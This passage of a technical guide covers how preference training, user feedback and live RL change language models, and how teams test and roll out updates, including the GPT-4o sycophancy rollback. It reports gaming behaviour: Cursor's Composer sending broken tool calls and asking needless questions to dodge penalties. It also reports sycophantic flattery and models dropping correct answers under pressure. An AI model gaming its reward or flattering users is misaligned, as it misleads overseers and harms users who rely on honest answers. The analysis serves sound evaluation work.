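|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degrade confidence, but the calibration errors they report are lower after training than before. The model was already overconfident from earlier RL, and higher accuracy narrowed the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. DPO did make confidence less useful for spotting mistakes, especially on school mathematics, where the measure of this fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

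This matters when software acts on the model's confidence. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when confidence is below a threshold. With the original model, it looked up documents for 25% to 31% of questions as the threshold went from 0.1 to 0.9, so changing the threshold had little effect. After SFT, the range was 2% to 84%. They recommend a light round of SFT after RL, using the model's own correct answers. Their training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the benefit will probably be smaller for a team whose users ask about other things.

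### Agreement with the user

Preference labels can train a model to agree with users. Blank and colleagues cite theoretical work by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which labels that favour replies matching the user's view lead a reward model to score agreement highly, and training then amplifies the tendency to agree.

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the labels rarely favor sycophantic responses. In Olmo 3's preference data, when only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The model still became much more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure, a tendency it inherited from the models that wrote the responses.

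The wording of the test also affects the results. Every model that Blank and colleagues tested gave way more often when the user named a specific wrong answer than when the user simply objected. A team that rewrites its test between releases could mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in the model.

### Safety training that later fine-tuning weakens

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing safety training even when the new data is harmless. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites evidence of this in several model families and in models adapted to medicine, finance and law. A company that trains a model only to sound friendlier can therefore end up with a less safe model, and the original developer's published safety results may no longer apply to it.

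Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, recommend estimating safety risk throughout fine-tuning and restricting updates accordingly. In tests on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this preserved safety and kept performance on the intended task competitive. Most product teams will find it easier to run the same safety tests before and after every fine-tuning job, including jobs unrelated to safety. Meta keeps safety data in both its SFT and DPO stages.

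### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Mixing in general-purpose data.** Meta added Llama 3.1's SFT and preference data to the corresponding training stages and tuned the proportions. The model's IFEval score rose from about 75% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7, but its MBPP score fell. Meta did not publish a run without the added data, so the benefit of adding it is uncertain.

The source of the general data can matter a lot. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the original GSM8K solutions, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead used correct solutions the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%. A team can do this with little effort by sampling answers from the current model on tasks it wants to protect and keeping the correct ones.

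Routing collapsed even though Yuan's training loss included an SFT term for the chosen responses. That term covered only responses in the preference data, none of which were routing labels. Yuan did not test the loss without the term, so the term may have prevented a worse result.

**Targeted pairs.** There is better evidence for pairs aimed at one known fault. Meta's annotators corrected replies that broke character, and violations in challenging internal chats fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of prompts, violations fell less, from about 27% to 16% by version 15. To reduce false refusals, a team should collect harmless requests that resemble the refused ones and pair a helpful answer with the refusal, while keeping pairs in which refusing is right.

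**Averaging weights.** A team can average each weight's values before and after training, hoping to keep most of the new behaviour and regain some of the lost ability. There is little evidence for this in preference training. Meta averages checkpoints only to make its reference model, and Nie and colleagues don't report any effect on lost abilities. With LoRA, the team can test averaging with little extra work and no further training by scaling the adapter's contribution to 25%, 50% and 75%. Halving it gives the midpoint between the two models, provided that the adapter contains only the preference training.

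### A regression suite with limits fixed in advance

A regression suite, the fixed set of tests a team runs on every candidate model, should report each task separately. In *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model did poorly on separate logic tests at the value of β that gave its best GSM8K score.

Because a small test can miss a large loss, Yuan counted a task as preserved only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its change lay within 5 points of zero, a limit set before the main runs. Extraction met this criterion, but tool calling did not. It lost only 3.5 points on average, but one of its intervals reached −5.3.

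The scoring rule needs as much care as the limit. Partway through Yuan's training, extraction accuracy seemed to have dropped to 62%, mostly because the model wrote "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan counted these as equal, accuracy was 99%. The lenient score is fair if a person reads the output, but the strict score is the right one if another program needs the exact text.

The following invented release table compares a support assistant's current model with a candidate whose replies customers prefer. Both models answer the same prompts, and the intervals are based on the number of prompts on which their results differ.

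| Test (invented figures) | Prompts | Current | Candidate | Change in points (90% interval) | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund sums correct | 500 | 94.0% | 93.4% | −0.6 (−2.1 to +0.9) | Fall of 3 | Pass |
| Policy answers correct | 500 | 88.0% | 86.4% | −1.6 (−4.0 to +0.8) | Fall of 3 | Unclear |
| Right department chosen | 500 | 95.0% | 89.0% | −6.0 (−8.1 to −3.9) | Fall of 3 | Fail |
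| Harmless requests refused | 400 | 2.0% | 6.5% | +4.5 (+2.6 to +6.4) | Rise of 2 | Fail |
| Harmful requests answered | 1,000 | 1.2% | 1.3% | +0.1 (−0.4 to +0.6) | Rise of 1 | Pass |
| Gives in to a wrong correction | 500 | 12.0% | 13.2% | +1.2 (−0.9 to +3.3) | Rise of 5 | Pass |

The team should not release this candidate, even though customers like its tone. It should read the 36 prompts on which the candidate newly chose the wrong department, because the cause could be a changed label format, which is easy to fix. It should add preference pairs that target the refusals, and test policy on more prompts, roughly 1,450 in total if the true loss is 1.6 points. Raising the limit to 4 after seeing the result would mean accepting a regression as a trade-off that nobody had agreed to.

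A longer test suite also produces more unclear verdicts by chance. If an unchanged model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. An unclear verdict should therefore be followed by a larger test, and only a clear failure should block the release.

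## Feedback from live users as training data

Once a model is in use, customers' reactions to its replies provide feedback at no labelling cost. A user signal is anything in those reactions that suggests how satisfied the user is. Explicit signals are opinions that users give deliberately, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies shown side by side. Implicit signals are actions that users take while getting something done, such as keeping an edit, sending a drafted reply or asking for a new version.

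Users know what they wanted, while an annotator has to guess. But nobody has told users what to judge, and most of what they do has several possible causes:

| Signal | Kind | What else could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Explicit | The user was being polite or enjoyed the flattery |
| Choice between two replies | Explicit | The user clicked either one to get on with the conversation |
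| Conversation continued | Implicit | The reply was wrong and the user is trying again |
| Response regenerated | Implicit | The user liked it and wanted a second version |
| Drafted reply sent | Implicit | The sender was in a hurry and didn't read it |
| Edit kept | Implicit | Nobody has looked at the code since |

### Who gives feedback

Pleased and displeased users press a feedback button more often than neutral users, according to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025). Asking everyone directly brings in some neutral users but annoys others, so no channel gives a representative sample.

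Suppose in 1,000 conversations 150 users are delighted, 750 are content and 100 are annoyed. If 10% of the delighted users, 8% of the annoyed users and none of the content users vote, the team sees 15 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, or 65% approval. If half of the annoyed users then stop using the product, approval rises to 79%, even though the replies are no better.

*Who's in Charge?* reports that the share of rated conversations that risked disempowering the user rose in Anthropic's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant, people's trust in it or the mix of people giving ratings had changed. Votes are more useful for comparing two models when users are randomly assigned to one or the other in the same week, because the same kinds of people then vote on both.

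### Complaints in the next message

Many users never press a feedback button but react in their next message, for instance by asking for the missing labels on a chart. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 real conversations and found feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of the later messages.

Users rarely gave praise, and sometimes gave it for the wrong reason. In chats from Chatbot Arena, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average and of lower quality. Liu and colleagues read them and found many users praising a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Training towards praised replies would reward models for complying with such requests.

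Complaints look more promising, because users often explain what to fix. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the replies that had drawn complaints, once using only the original request and once using the complaint as well. A reward model scored the second version higher 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it didn't. SFT on the rewrites that used complaints improved results on MT-Bench's short questions but not on a benchmark of longer, harder ones.

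Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the judges are at fault. They planted four kinds of error, one at a time, in each of 500 good answers, giving 2,000 faulty versions. One kind leaves out an essential detail, such as the condition without which a database command deletes every user. They then had a model revise each faulty version with and without simulated feedback, and repeated the test on 1,000 real conversations. The last column shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judge, preferred the fixed answer in cases where the model made the fix only with feedback.

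| Revising model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The results on planted errors are stronger than those on real complaints. The automatic check of whether an answer was fixed agreed well with people on planted errors (κ of 0.81) but much less on real complaints (κ of 0.24), where "fixed" also means only that the reply did what one user asked.

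A user's feedback may not apply to anyone else. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, training the model to make every pasta recipe vegan would be a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real user feedback, and it judged that only 47.9% of cases should apply to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer marked 86.1% of a sample of these judgments as correct. A team that trains on complaints should therefore sort them first. When it evaluates the trained model, it should show the judge the complaints it kept, or the judge may miss the improvement.

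### Meta's attempt to predict user reactions

Nie and colleagues tried five signals for Meta's chat characters: whether the user continued within 10 minutes, reacted with a love emoji, gave a thumbs-up, gave a thumbs-down, or wrote a comment. For most signals they trained a classifier, usually with 8 billion parameters, to predict the probability of the signal from the character's description, the conversation and the reply. The loss is the negative log of the probability the classifier gave to what the user did.

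Two of the classifiers, for continuing and for thumbs-up, gave scores that correlated highly with the main reward model's and rose from version 7 to version 12. But version 12 failed its live test, so the classifiers' agreement with the reward model was probably less reassuring than it seemed.

Nie and colleagues then found four biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final, concrete answer. The classifier therefore favours wordy answers over questions, even when the question made the good answer possible.
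- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where people say thank you and good night. The classifier learns to score flattery highly, a fault linked to the sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025.
- The ratio of positive to negative signals differs between types of use, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A classifier can predict well by recognising the type of use and ignoring the quality of the reply.
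- The classifier relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

The last two both arise because a user signal comes from one reply in one conversation, so the classifier has to separate the effect of the reply from everything else. A preference pair compares two replies to the same conversation, so anything about the conversation itself cancels out. GRPO would remove some of this error because it also compares replies to the same prompt, but a model could still raise its score by making an ordinary chat sound more like role-play.

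Meta chose to use the classifiers to help select SFT data rather than as a direct reward in RL. A model writes several replies to a prompt, and the highest-scoring reply joins the training set if it passes a threshold. This limits the damage a bad score can do. Suppose a model ends 1% of its replies with flattery and the classifier always ranks flattery first. Picking the best of eight replies raises the share to 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, while RL against the same classifier could raise it to nearly 100%.

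The protection weakens with repetition, since a second round of the same selection would bring the share to 47%. Meta reduced the risk further by adding the user signals to its main reward model's ranking instead of ranking by them alone. Nie and colleagues still consider the use of such signals in RL an open question.

### Cursor's live reinforcement learning

The strongest public case for learning directly from use comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing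 a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion is therefore worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming similar traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main improvement was fewer interruptions.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs its test suites and releases the new checkpoint if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the training data comes from almost the same model that Cursor is training.

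Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch. One likely reason is that each live request gets only one reply and one reaction, so a bad reaction doesn't show whether the reply was poor or the request was hard. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an open-source imitation of the Tab method, notes that having only one reply per request rules out GRPO.

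RLinf's 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 on code completion, but the feedback came from an LLM judge instead of users because the team had too little real traffic. The results therefore don't show whether learning from users works.

Cursor had enough traffic to train on live feedback. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, agent edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but a team that releases several checkpoints a day can accumulate them quickly. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Response times also fell by 10.3%, so some of the drop in complaints may be due to shorter waits rather than better answers.

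The model also found two ways to exploit the reward. The first relied on Cursor discarding examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed call to a file reader. Composer learned to send a broken call on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a task has a 30% chance of success. Attempting the task then earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call effectively earns 0 because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

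The second exploit was harder to spot because asking a clarifying question is the right response to an ambiguous request. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The reward never penalised unnecessary questions, and without a fix the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits.

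Both exploits arose because Composer could avoid a penalty by not attempting the change. Tab deliberately gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing because it is meant to stay silent when unsure, but a user who has asked Composer for a change needs an attempt. Meta's thumbs-up classifier had the opposite fault and penalised clarifying questions. The share of replies that only ask a question is therefore worth tracking in any product that trains on user signals.

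Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed in live use, because real users complain when the model fails them. They say a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet even with real users. At Meta, for example, users' thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery.

### Why a kept edit is better evidence than a thumbs-up

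A programmer who keeps a bad edit may find that the code doesn't run, a test fails, or a colleague objects, whereas a mistaken thumbs-up has no consequences for the person who gave it. Nearly everyone who receives an edit also keeps or rejects it, so the signal doesn't depend on who chooses to give feedback, and each decision refers to one specific piece of output.

What users do after accepting a suggestion is also informative, since they may delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how Copilot was first optimised for acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub then added a measure of how many accepted characters stay in the code, and reports a 20% rise in that number and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

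User feedback is a weaker signal when nobody checks the code. A beginner may keep everything the agent writes, and a security hole can survive for years because it causes no visible trouble. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, too soon to reveal such faults. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished result.

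Outside programming, the nearest equivalent is text that the user is responsible for, such as a support agent's reply to a customer. Even there, an edit doesn't prove that the draft was faulty. In T-Tech's support system, more than a third of the actions that operators rejected were acceptable. The share of a draft that the agent keeps is probably a better measure than whether the agent changed it at all.

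### Filtering out careless votes

Some products occasionally show two replies and ask which is better. This gives real preference pairs, but a user in a hurry may click at random, and the team can't plant test questions in other people's conversations. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two replies from models of different strength. People who read both should choose the stronger model more often, while people who click at random will choose each about half the time:

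P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often attentive people prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should choose the stronger model about 37 times out of 50, and a user with η = 0.2 about 27 times. These counts typically vary by three or four by chance, so 50 votes distinguish these two users fairly well. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users and then how attentive each one is, and the team drops the votes of the least attentive users.

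Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who cast 50 votes each. They kept the top 80% of users and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO. The table gives its win rate against the model before training.

| Prompts and users | All votes | Filtered votes |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, a few careless users | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback, attentiveness varies smoothly | 58% | 64% |
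| HelpSteer3, a few careless users | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3, attentiveness varies smoothly | 67% | 68% |

When the same model wrote both replies, filtering gained nothing, as the formula predicts.

Real users would be harder to sort than the simulated ones, who either agreed with a reward model or chose at random. A real user who always picks the longer reply may look attentive because the stronger model writes more, and one with unusual tastes may look careless. The formula can't distinguish an attentive user for whom μ is 0.6 from an inattentive one (η = 0.2) for whom μ is 1, because both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li handle this by assuming that μ is known and the same for everyone.

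Using two different writers also brings back the problem of surface features that predict the label, and few customers will ever cast 50 votes. The method seems most useful for removing the clearest cases of random clicking in a large product with regular users.

### Designing the form

The wording and layout of the form also affect what a vote means. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay to inspect 40 products. Eight had no way to give feedback on the AI features. The others almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often. The researchers also had 24 eBay experts assess existing forms and tested a prototype with 13 eBay users.

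Participants recognised thumbs at once and mostly preferred them to five stars, which one called "too many shades of gray". But even with a single generated text on the screen, some thought the thumbs referred to that text and others to the whole feature. If a team attaches a vote meant for the feature to one reply, the label is wrong. Placing the thumbs directly below the reply reduced the confusion but did not remove it, and a label such as "Share feedback on image" should help more.

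For serious problems such as harmful content, some participants skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for a way to report the problem. A low rate of thumbs-down is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. Frik and colleagues recommend a separate option for reporting problems.

Most participants liked having a short list of reasons and a box for comments. The reasons are more useful for training than the vote, because "inaccurate" identifies a fault that affects every user, while "not what I was looking for" may reflect one person's needs. There were few participants, all eBay customers aged 36 to 70, so the details may not carry over to other products.

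### Consent and personal data

A user who taps a thumbs-up may be sharing much more than a vote. In the eBay study, many participants expected the conversation to be sent with their complaint, but only two mentioned that details they had not typed, such as their location or purchase history, might be sent too.

Most of the products Frik and colleagues examined did not explain what happens to feedback, including whether it trains a model for everyone or only adjusts the user's own recommendations. Where a privacy notice existed, it usually appeared after the user had clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and sometimes after the vote had been sent. The "Learn more" links mostly led to general policies that rarely covered feedback. Terms that permit training may therefore be formally valid while few of the people giving feedback know about them.

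Companies can make it clearer to users what they are agreeing to. WildChat, one of the datasets that Liu and colleagues studied, gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversation logs. A company with paying customers can put a sentence next to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons saying that the conversation may be used for training, and let people vote without allowing this. It also has to check its contracts with business customers, because employees can't necessarily agree on their employer's behalf. If it uses an outside model provider, it has to check that provider's terms too, since they may restrict training another model on the outputs. Terms change, so each record should include the date and version that the user accepted.

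Developers should remove personal data from conversations before anyone reads or labels them. Meta uses both fixed rules and models to detect high-risk identifiers at the first stage of its data pipeline, so annotators and training runs receive only filtered text. Rules work well for identifiers with a regular form, such as card numbers and email addresses, but detecting names and postal addresses requires a model that uses context.

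Filters for personal identifiers miss some of them. If 50,000 conversations contain two identifiers each and the filters find 99%, 1,000 remain. A description such as "the only dentist in our village" can also identify someone without naming them. Dropping whole conversations about health, legal disputes or family conflict is cruder but safer, and a team that wants to improve its refund answers loses little useful data by doing so.

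Filtering out careless voters conflicts with privacy because it requires a history of each person's choices. The calculation works with a random number in place of the account name, and the team can store the key that links the two separately. If a customer asks for deletion, the team needs that key to find the person's records and leave them out of the next training set. Deleting the records doesn't remove their influence from a model already trained on them, so a team that promises deletion should specify whether it means only the records or also their influence on the model.

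## Testing, releasing and rolling back an updated model

A release decision is a judgement about whether to give users a model now, based on incomplete evidence and the likely consequences of a mistake. Passing an evaluation means only that the model's score on one test met a set threshold. It can be right to delay a model that passed every test if a tester has noticed a problem that no test measures, or to release one that failed a test if better evidence contradicts the result.

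Releasing a bad model and delaying a good one rarely do equal harm. Suppose releasing a bad model does ten times as much damage as delaying a good one by a week. If a week is long enough to find out whether the model is bad, waiting makes sense whenever the chance that it is bad is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A team can therefore be right to hold back a candidate that it believes is probably fine.

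### From offline tests to live traffic

Each stage exposes more people to the new model than the one before:

| Stage | Who uses the new model | What the stage can reveal | What it easily misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Nobody | Lost abilities, large changes in quality | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| Expert use | A few staff | An odd tone, habits that show over a long conversation | How common a fault is |
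| Safety tests | People trying to provoke harm | Known dangers | Harm to people who ask for nothing harmful |
| Small A/B test | A few percent of users | Changes in what users do | Slow harm, and anything the team doesn't measure |
| Staged rollout | A growing share of users | Rare faults, overloaded servers | Faults that users don't report |
| Monitoring | Everyone | Problems that appear as users adapt | Gradual change with nothing to compare it to |

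A rollback, which returns everyone to an earlier version, can follow any of the live stages.

An A/B test and a staged rollout both give the new model to only some users at first. The A/B test measures whether the new model is better, so it needs random groups of a fixed size. The rollout limits the damage if the model is worse. Suppose a product has 100,000 conversations a day and the new model fails badly in 1 of every 10,000. At 1% of traffic, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a day is about 10%, so a first day without failures is weak evidence that the model doesn't have this problem. At 10% of traffic, the chance is about 63%.

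OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a further check before anyone uses the model. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow it, removes the old model's last reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Automatic graders then count how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour appear in the new replies. The predicted rates typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5.

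In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested replaying past conversations with the new model. In 13 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed greatly, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, while tests built from difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 20 behaviours, however, replay did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its largest miss was a behaviour it predicted would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, which actually occurred 35.2 times. A small team can copy the basic method by replaying a few thousand of last week's conversations and counting the faults it worries about.

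### How Meta designs an A/B test

Nie and colleagues run an A/B test for every update to Meta's chat characters. They randomly assign eligible users to the new model or the current one, usually with 10% of traffic in each group, and compare the groups over seven days.

Engagement breadth is the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over all users in the group. Engagement depth is the total use per user, such as the number of messages sent, averaged only over users who were active at all. For both measures,

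lift (%) = 100 × (new model's average / current model's average − 1)

Suppose users with the current model are active on 30.0% of days and users with the new one on 31.2%. The lift in breadth is 100 × (0.312 / 0.300 − 1) = 4.0%, although the difference is 1.2 percentage points.

Both averages are estimates, so the ratio is uncertain at the top and the bottom. Nie and colleagues handle this with Fieller's theorem, a result from 1954. Write T and C for the averages of the test and control groups, and s_T and s_C for their standard errors. The 95% interval contains every ratio r for which

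(T − r × C)² / (s_T² + r² × s_C²) ≤ 1.96²

If r is the true ratio, T − r × C should be close to zero, and the interval contains the values of r for which the difference from zero could easily be chance. Suppose the share of active days in the example has a standard deviation of 0.3 across users. With 100,000 users in each group, the interval for the lift runs from 3.1% to 4.9%. With 1,000 users in each, it runs from −4.6% to +13.4%, so the change could be harmful.

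Under the same assumptions, detecting a true lift of 2% with 80% probability takes about 39,000 users per group. A test that splits 5,000 users into two equal groups could reliably detect only lifts of about 8% or more. For a product of that size, blind comparisons by people who know the product give more information than a live test, although a live test can still catch a severe failure.

Depth can mislead because it leaves out inactive users, and the model can influence who is active. Suppose 30 of 100 users in the control group send 20 messages each. In the test group, 30 of 100 users do the same, and three others who would otherwise have stayed away send 5 messages each. Depth falls from 20 to 18.6, a lift of −6.8%, though nobody is sending fewer messages. The average across all 100 users rises by 2.5%. A team should report that figure as well, because random assignment makes the whole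 groups comparable but not their active members.

### What Meta's eight tests found

These are the lifts for the versions that Meta deployed after its public launch, with 95% intervals:

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (−1.7 to +1.0) | +3.5% (−0.8 to +8.0) |
| 9 | +1.7% (+0.7 to +2.8) | +1.4% (−3.0 to +6.0) |
| 10 | +2.1% (+0.9 to +3.3) | +3.8% (+0.4 to +7.3) |
| 11 | +4.5% (+3.5 to +5.5) | +18.2% (+15.8 to +20.7) |
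| 12 | +0.05% (−0.4 to +0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| 13 | +2.1% (+1.6 to +2.7) | +19.4% (+17.2 to +21.7) |
| 14 | +8.8% (+6.5 to +11.2) | +11.2% (+7.4 to +15.2) |
| 15 | +0.4% (−0.1 to +0.9) | +5.0% (+4.0 to +6.0) |

Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, although Nie and colleagues report seven. Version 8 lost a little breadth, and version 12, the over-optimised one, lost depth. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had intervals entirely above zero for both measures. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

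An A/B test of a release measures the combined effect of every change in it, so a team that wants to know what its preference training achieved has to test the training separately. Version 9 also introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a test against a text-only baseline, the same as the gain from the whole release. Version 10 also let the model decide when to send a picture, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of that version's gain.

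The results also show the limits of a rule based on one offline number. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the 65% limit on reward-model win rates that Meta set after version 12, but they list a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic for version 14. Applying the limit strictly would have blocked that version, which had the largest gain in breadth.

### Whether engagement measures benefit

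Engagement measures how much people use a product, and whether more use means a better model depends on why they use it. For an entertainment product, returning the next day is reasonable evidence that someone enjoyed it. A customer who returns to a support assistant the next day probably still has the problem, so an increase in engagement could mean a worse model. The share of customers who don't need to ask again is a better measure for support.

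Even for general chat, some evidence suggests that heavy use can go with worse wellbeing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and lonely people may use a chatbot more, but a rise in use still can't count as a benefit without other evidence.

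The two goals can also conflict. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says people return because the product is useful. That is often true, but an engagement test can't distinguish those users from people who return because the model flatters them.

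Choosing a measure of benefit before the test, such as whether a problem stayed solved or how users rate the advice a month later, can reduce the risk of releasing a model that users like but that doesn't help them. A seven-day test is too short to reveal a style that users enjoy in the first week but find tiresome by the fourth. Keeping a few percent of users on the old model for a month or two after release lets the team compare the two models for slower effects.

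### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. This was the fifth major update in under a year to focus on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong with the update.

Engineers had developed several changes separately, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

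For example, suppose the main reward takes 1 point off a flattering reply, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. With any one change, flattery still loses 0.6 points, so testing each change separately would reveal no problem. With all three, it gains 0.2 points, and training starts to produce more of it. OpenAI hasn't published a test that adds the changes one by one, so its explanation remains a plausible reconstruction.

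The combined model did well on offline evaluations. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried it and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively.

The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the tone team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the model because users in the test had liked it.

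The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that the idea had potential. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

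The rollback didn't remove the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that it was the March update, known as GG, which chief executive Sam Altman had also called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, some of them after the rollback. These cases can't show how much the model contributed. Before a release, a team should therefore decide which earlier version it would return to and check that version for the fault the team most wants to avoid.

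### The argument for launching, premise by premise

The case for releasing HH can be written out as follows:

1. The model did well on offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
2. It passed the safety tests.
3. Users in the A/B test preferred it and came back more often.
4. A model that passes all these tests is better for users.
5. The testers' unease was only an impression, and impressions should count for less than measurements.
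6. So OpenAI should release the model.

The first three premises were true as far as anyone knew, but the fourth was false. It holds only if the tests cover every important way the model could have got worse, and none of them tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm caused by malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model harms people who ask in good faith.

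The third premise also gave weaker support than it seemed to. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had trained this model on thumbs votes. A high vote score therefore partly reflected how well the training had taught the model to get votes. Testing on more users would have made the score more precise but would not have fixed this problem.

The fifth premise is reasonable when a measurement and an impression concern the same quality. If a tester thinks the model has got worse at arithmetic but its score on 500 arithmetic questions hasn't dropped, the score should outweigh the impression. Here the testers had noticed something that no test measured, so there was no score to set against their impression.

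In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says the biggest miss was letting the metrics overrule the testers. That criticism is fair, but a rule that testers' objections always block a release would stop many good ones, because people who know a model well often dislike any change to it. It is better to turn the complaint into a test. The team could have taken 200 conversations in which users describe a plan, collected replies from the old and new models, and counted unearned praise in each. This would have taken a few days and required no new science, since Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

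### What OpenAI promised and what followed

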